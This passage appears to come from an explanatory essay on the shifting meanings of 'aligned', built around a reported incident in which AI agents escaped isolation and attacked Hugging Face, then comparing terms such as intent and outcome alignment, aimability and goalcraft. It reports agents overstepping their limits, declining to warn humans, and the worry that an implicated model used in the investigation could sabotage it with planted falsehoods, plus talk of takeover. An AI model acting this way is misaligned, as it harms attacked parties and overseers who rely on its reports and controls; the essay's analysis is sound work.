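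Agents that refused to join the attack raise another difficulty. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer that draws on METR's findings, reports that three agents considered warning humans but none tried. If an agent could have warned someone but only declined to take part, it didn't exceed its authority. But a firm would expect a loyal employee who found 700 colleagues committing a burglary to report it.

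### Using a suspect as an investigator

After the attack, OpenAI planned to strengthen its security, monitor chains of thought more closely, and change how it trains and audits its models. These steps make sense on either reading of "aligned", since a company should fix a security gap whether the system that exploited it had strayed from its target or was working against the company.

It did matter that OpenAI stopped seeing the attack as only a security problem. A company can fix a security problem by repairing its network, but if its models also resort to strategies nobody wants, they may do so again somewhere else, so the company needs to change the models too. But the fit reading is enough to justify this conclusion, because it follows from how the models behave and doesn't require deciding whose side they are on.

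Loyalty mattered more in the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They didn't have time to read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI. According to Mother Jones, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

If GPT-5.6 Sol was merely unreliable, the investigators could check a sample of its work and estimate how often it went wrong. If it was on the attackers' side, a sample might mislead the investigators, because the model could put false statements where they were least likely to look. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it if it had.

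The faults they did find were mostly those of a careless investigator. Wijk told a reporter that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the attackers' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change. If he is right, future investigators will need to know more about a model's motives before they use it as an assistant, even if its overall error rate is low.

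People who agree that the agents were misaligned can still disagree about how worried to be. Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Engadget's reporter thought the incident showed a failure of safeguards and didn't mean that rogue agents were about to take over. They disagree about what more capable agents will do next and whether anyone will be able to stop them, and neither reading of "misaligned" could resolve that disagreement.

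### Several words instead of one

Some people think we should stop asking what "aligned" really means and use different words for different things. One proposal is to say "intent alignment" for what a system is trying to do and "outcome alignment" for the results it produces. The devoted bookkeeper who adds badly has intent alignment but not outcome alignment. The murderous system behind perfect safeguards never has intent alignment, though it has outcome alignment for as long as the safeguards hold.

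Outcome alignment depends partly on a system's surroundings. If OpenAI's isolation had worked, the same agents could have reasoned the same way without reaching Hugging Face. An engineer might therefore object that outcome alignment isn't a property of the model. One defender of the concept, who was also among those who recalled how MIRI chose the word "alignment", thinks we need it anyway, because people want good outcomes and a narrower concept may distract researchers from them. He has mostly given up on getting everyone to use "alignment" the same way, and recommends saying which kind one means whenever it matters.

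Jha and colleagues, who found three ways of filling in what is being aligned with what, recommend qualified terms such as "Preference Alignment". A system has this if it has something like preferences and those preferences are desirable by some stated standard. A sceptic can then say whether she doubts that a language model has preferences at all, or accepts that it does but thinks the standard is a bad one. If a researcher says only that his model is "misaligned", he may not know which of these objections she has.

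The source of a harm may need its own label too. Jha and colleagues discuss facial recognition software that performs worse on darker-skinned people because its training data included too few of them. More varied data could make the software more accurate. But someone who fears the police will use it oppressively may not want it more accurate, and developers can't tell from the word "misaligned" which problem to fix.

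*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a post in an online forum, proposes a different split, between "aimability" and "goalcraft". A system is aimable if it does what its creator, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. Goalcraft is the work of choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. A chatbot that faithfully helps a fraudster is aimable, but its goal is bad. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of aimability, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen it as a goal.

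The post argues that without a separate word for goalcraft, researchers can publish measurable progress on aimability as work on alignment, and so may neglect the question of which goals a very powerful system should have. It compares this to a single field that covers both engine design and satellite navigation because a good car needs both. Most engineers can improve an engine without knowing where the driver wants to go.

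Grietzer (2024) criticises the assumption that we can settle how to give an AI system values without considering which values to give it. One training method may convey some goals easily and others badly, while another does the reverse. If so, the choice of method limits the choice of goals, much as a navigator can't send a car over hills it can't climb.

Grietzer nevertheless wants people to stop talking about "the Alignment Problem", because he counts at least six problems called that. They include preventing a takeover, making AI reasoning intelligible, and getting systems to solve problems as specified. Some researchers call progress on the last of these alignment work, while others dismiss it as capability work that is called alignment because the name is more respectable. Grietzer thinks both sides should say how they expect more reliable systems to affect the risk of a takeover. They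 may well disagree about that, but using the same word makes it easy to argue instead about who is entitled to it.

The terms "aimability" and "goalcraft" don't settle whether "aligned" means fit or loyalty. A temporary worker and a devoted one may both do exactly what the firm intends, so both are aimable. We still need "intent alignment" to describe what they are trying to do, and perhaps "loyalty" to say whether they would turn down a better offer. "Aimability" and "goalcraft" mainly separate meeting a target from choosing one, whereas "intent alignment" and "outcome alignment" specify what we compare with the target.

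### The bare word in law and news

The main objection to splitting the word is that most people will keep using it without the distinction. A new term can help those who adopt it, but it can't change what everyone else understands by the old one. Christiano explained intent alignment on a podcast in 2021, but OpenAI and METR both simply wrote "misalignment" in August 2026.

Laws are particularly hard to revise. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and calls for appropriate methods of evaluation, but its discussion of audits doesn't distinguish between kinds of alignment. An auditor who checks for demographic bias needs very different methods from one who checks whether a system can copy itself to other computers. Either could report that a model had passed an alignment audit, which might wrongly reassure an official worried about the other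 problem.

Journalists have to explain the word quickly or replace it. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* explains alignment as making sure an AI system behaves as desired, which is close to the fit reading. But its subheading describes the AI as "going rogue", and a rogue is normally someone who has turned against the people he should answer to. A reader could see the problem as one of fit or of whose side the AI was on.

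According to the forum post that proposed "goalcraft", people hear "aligned" as just a more sophisticated word for "good". Its author ran informal polls on Twitter and found people fairly evenly divided over whether AI alignment meant making AI aimable or making it good. Twitter polls aren't a reliable guide to the public, but these suggest that the word means different things even to people interested in the subject.

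Suppose a supplier's engineer tells a town council that a new chatbot is "aligned". She means that it followed its written rules in 98% of tests. One councillor thinks she means that it will put residents first, and another that it will never turn against the council. The new vocabulary could prevent both misunderstandings, but only if the councillors learned it as well as the engineer.

She could also keep the old word and name the target, as in "aligned with the council's written rules in 98% of our tests". The councillors would then know what she measured and could more easily ask about what she didn't. But the public wouldn't learn the target if the local newspaper reported only that the council had bought an aligned chatbot.
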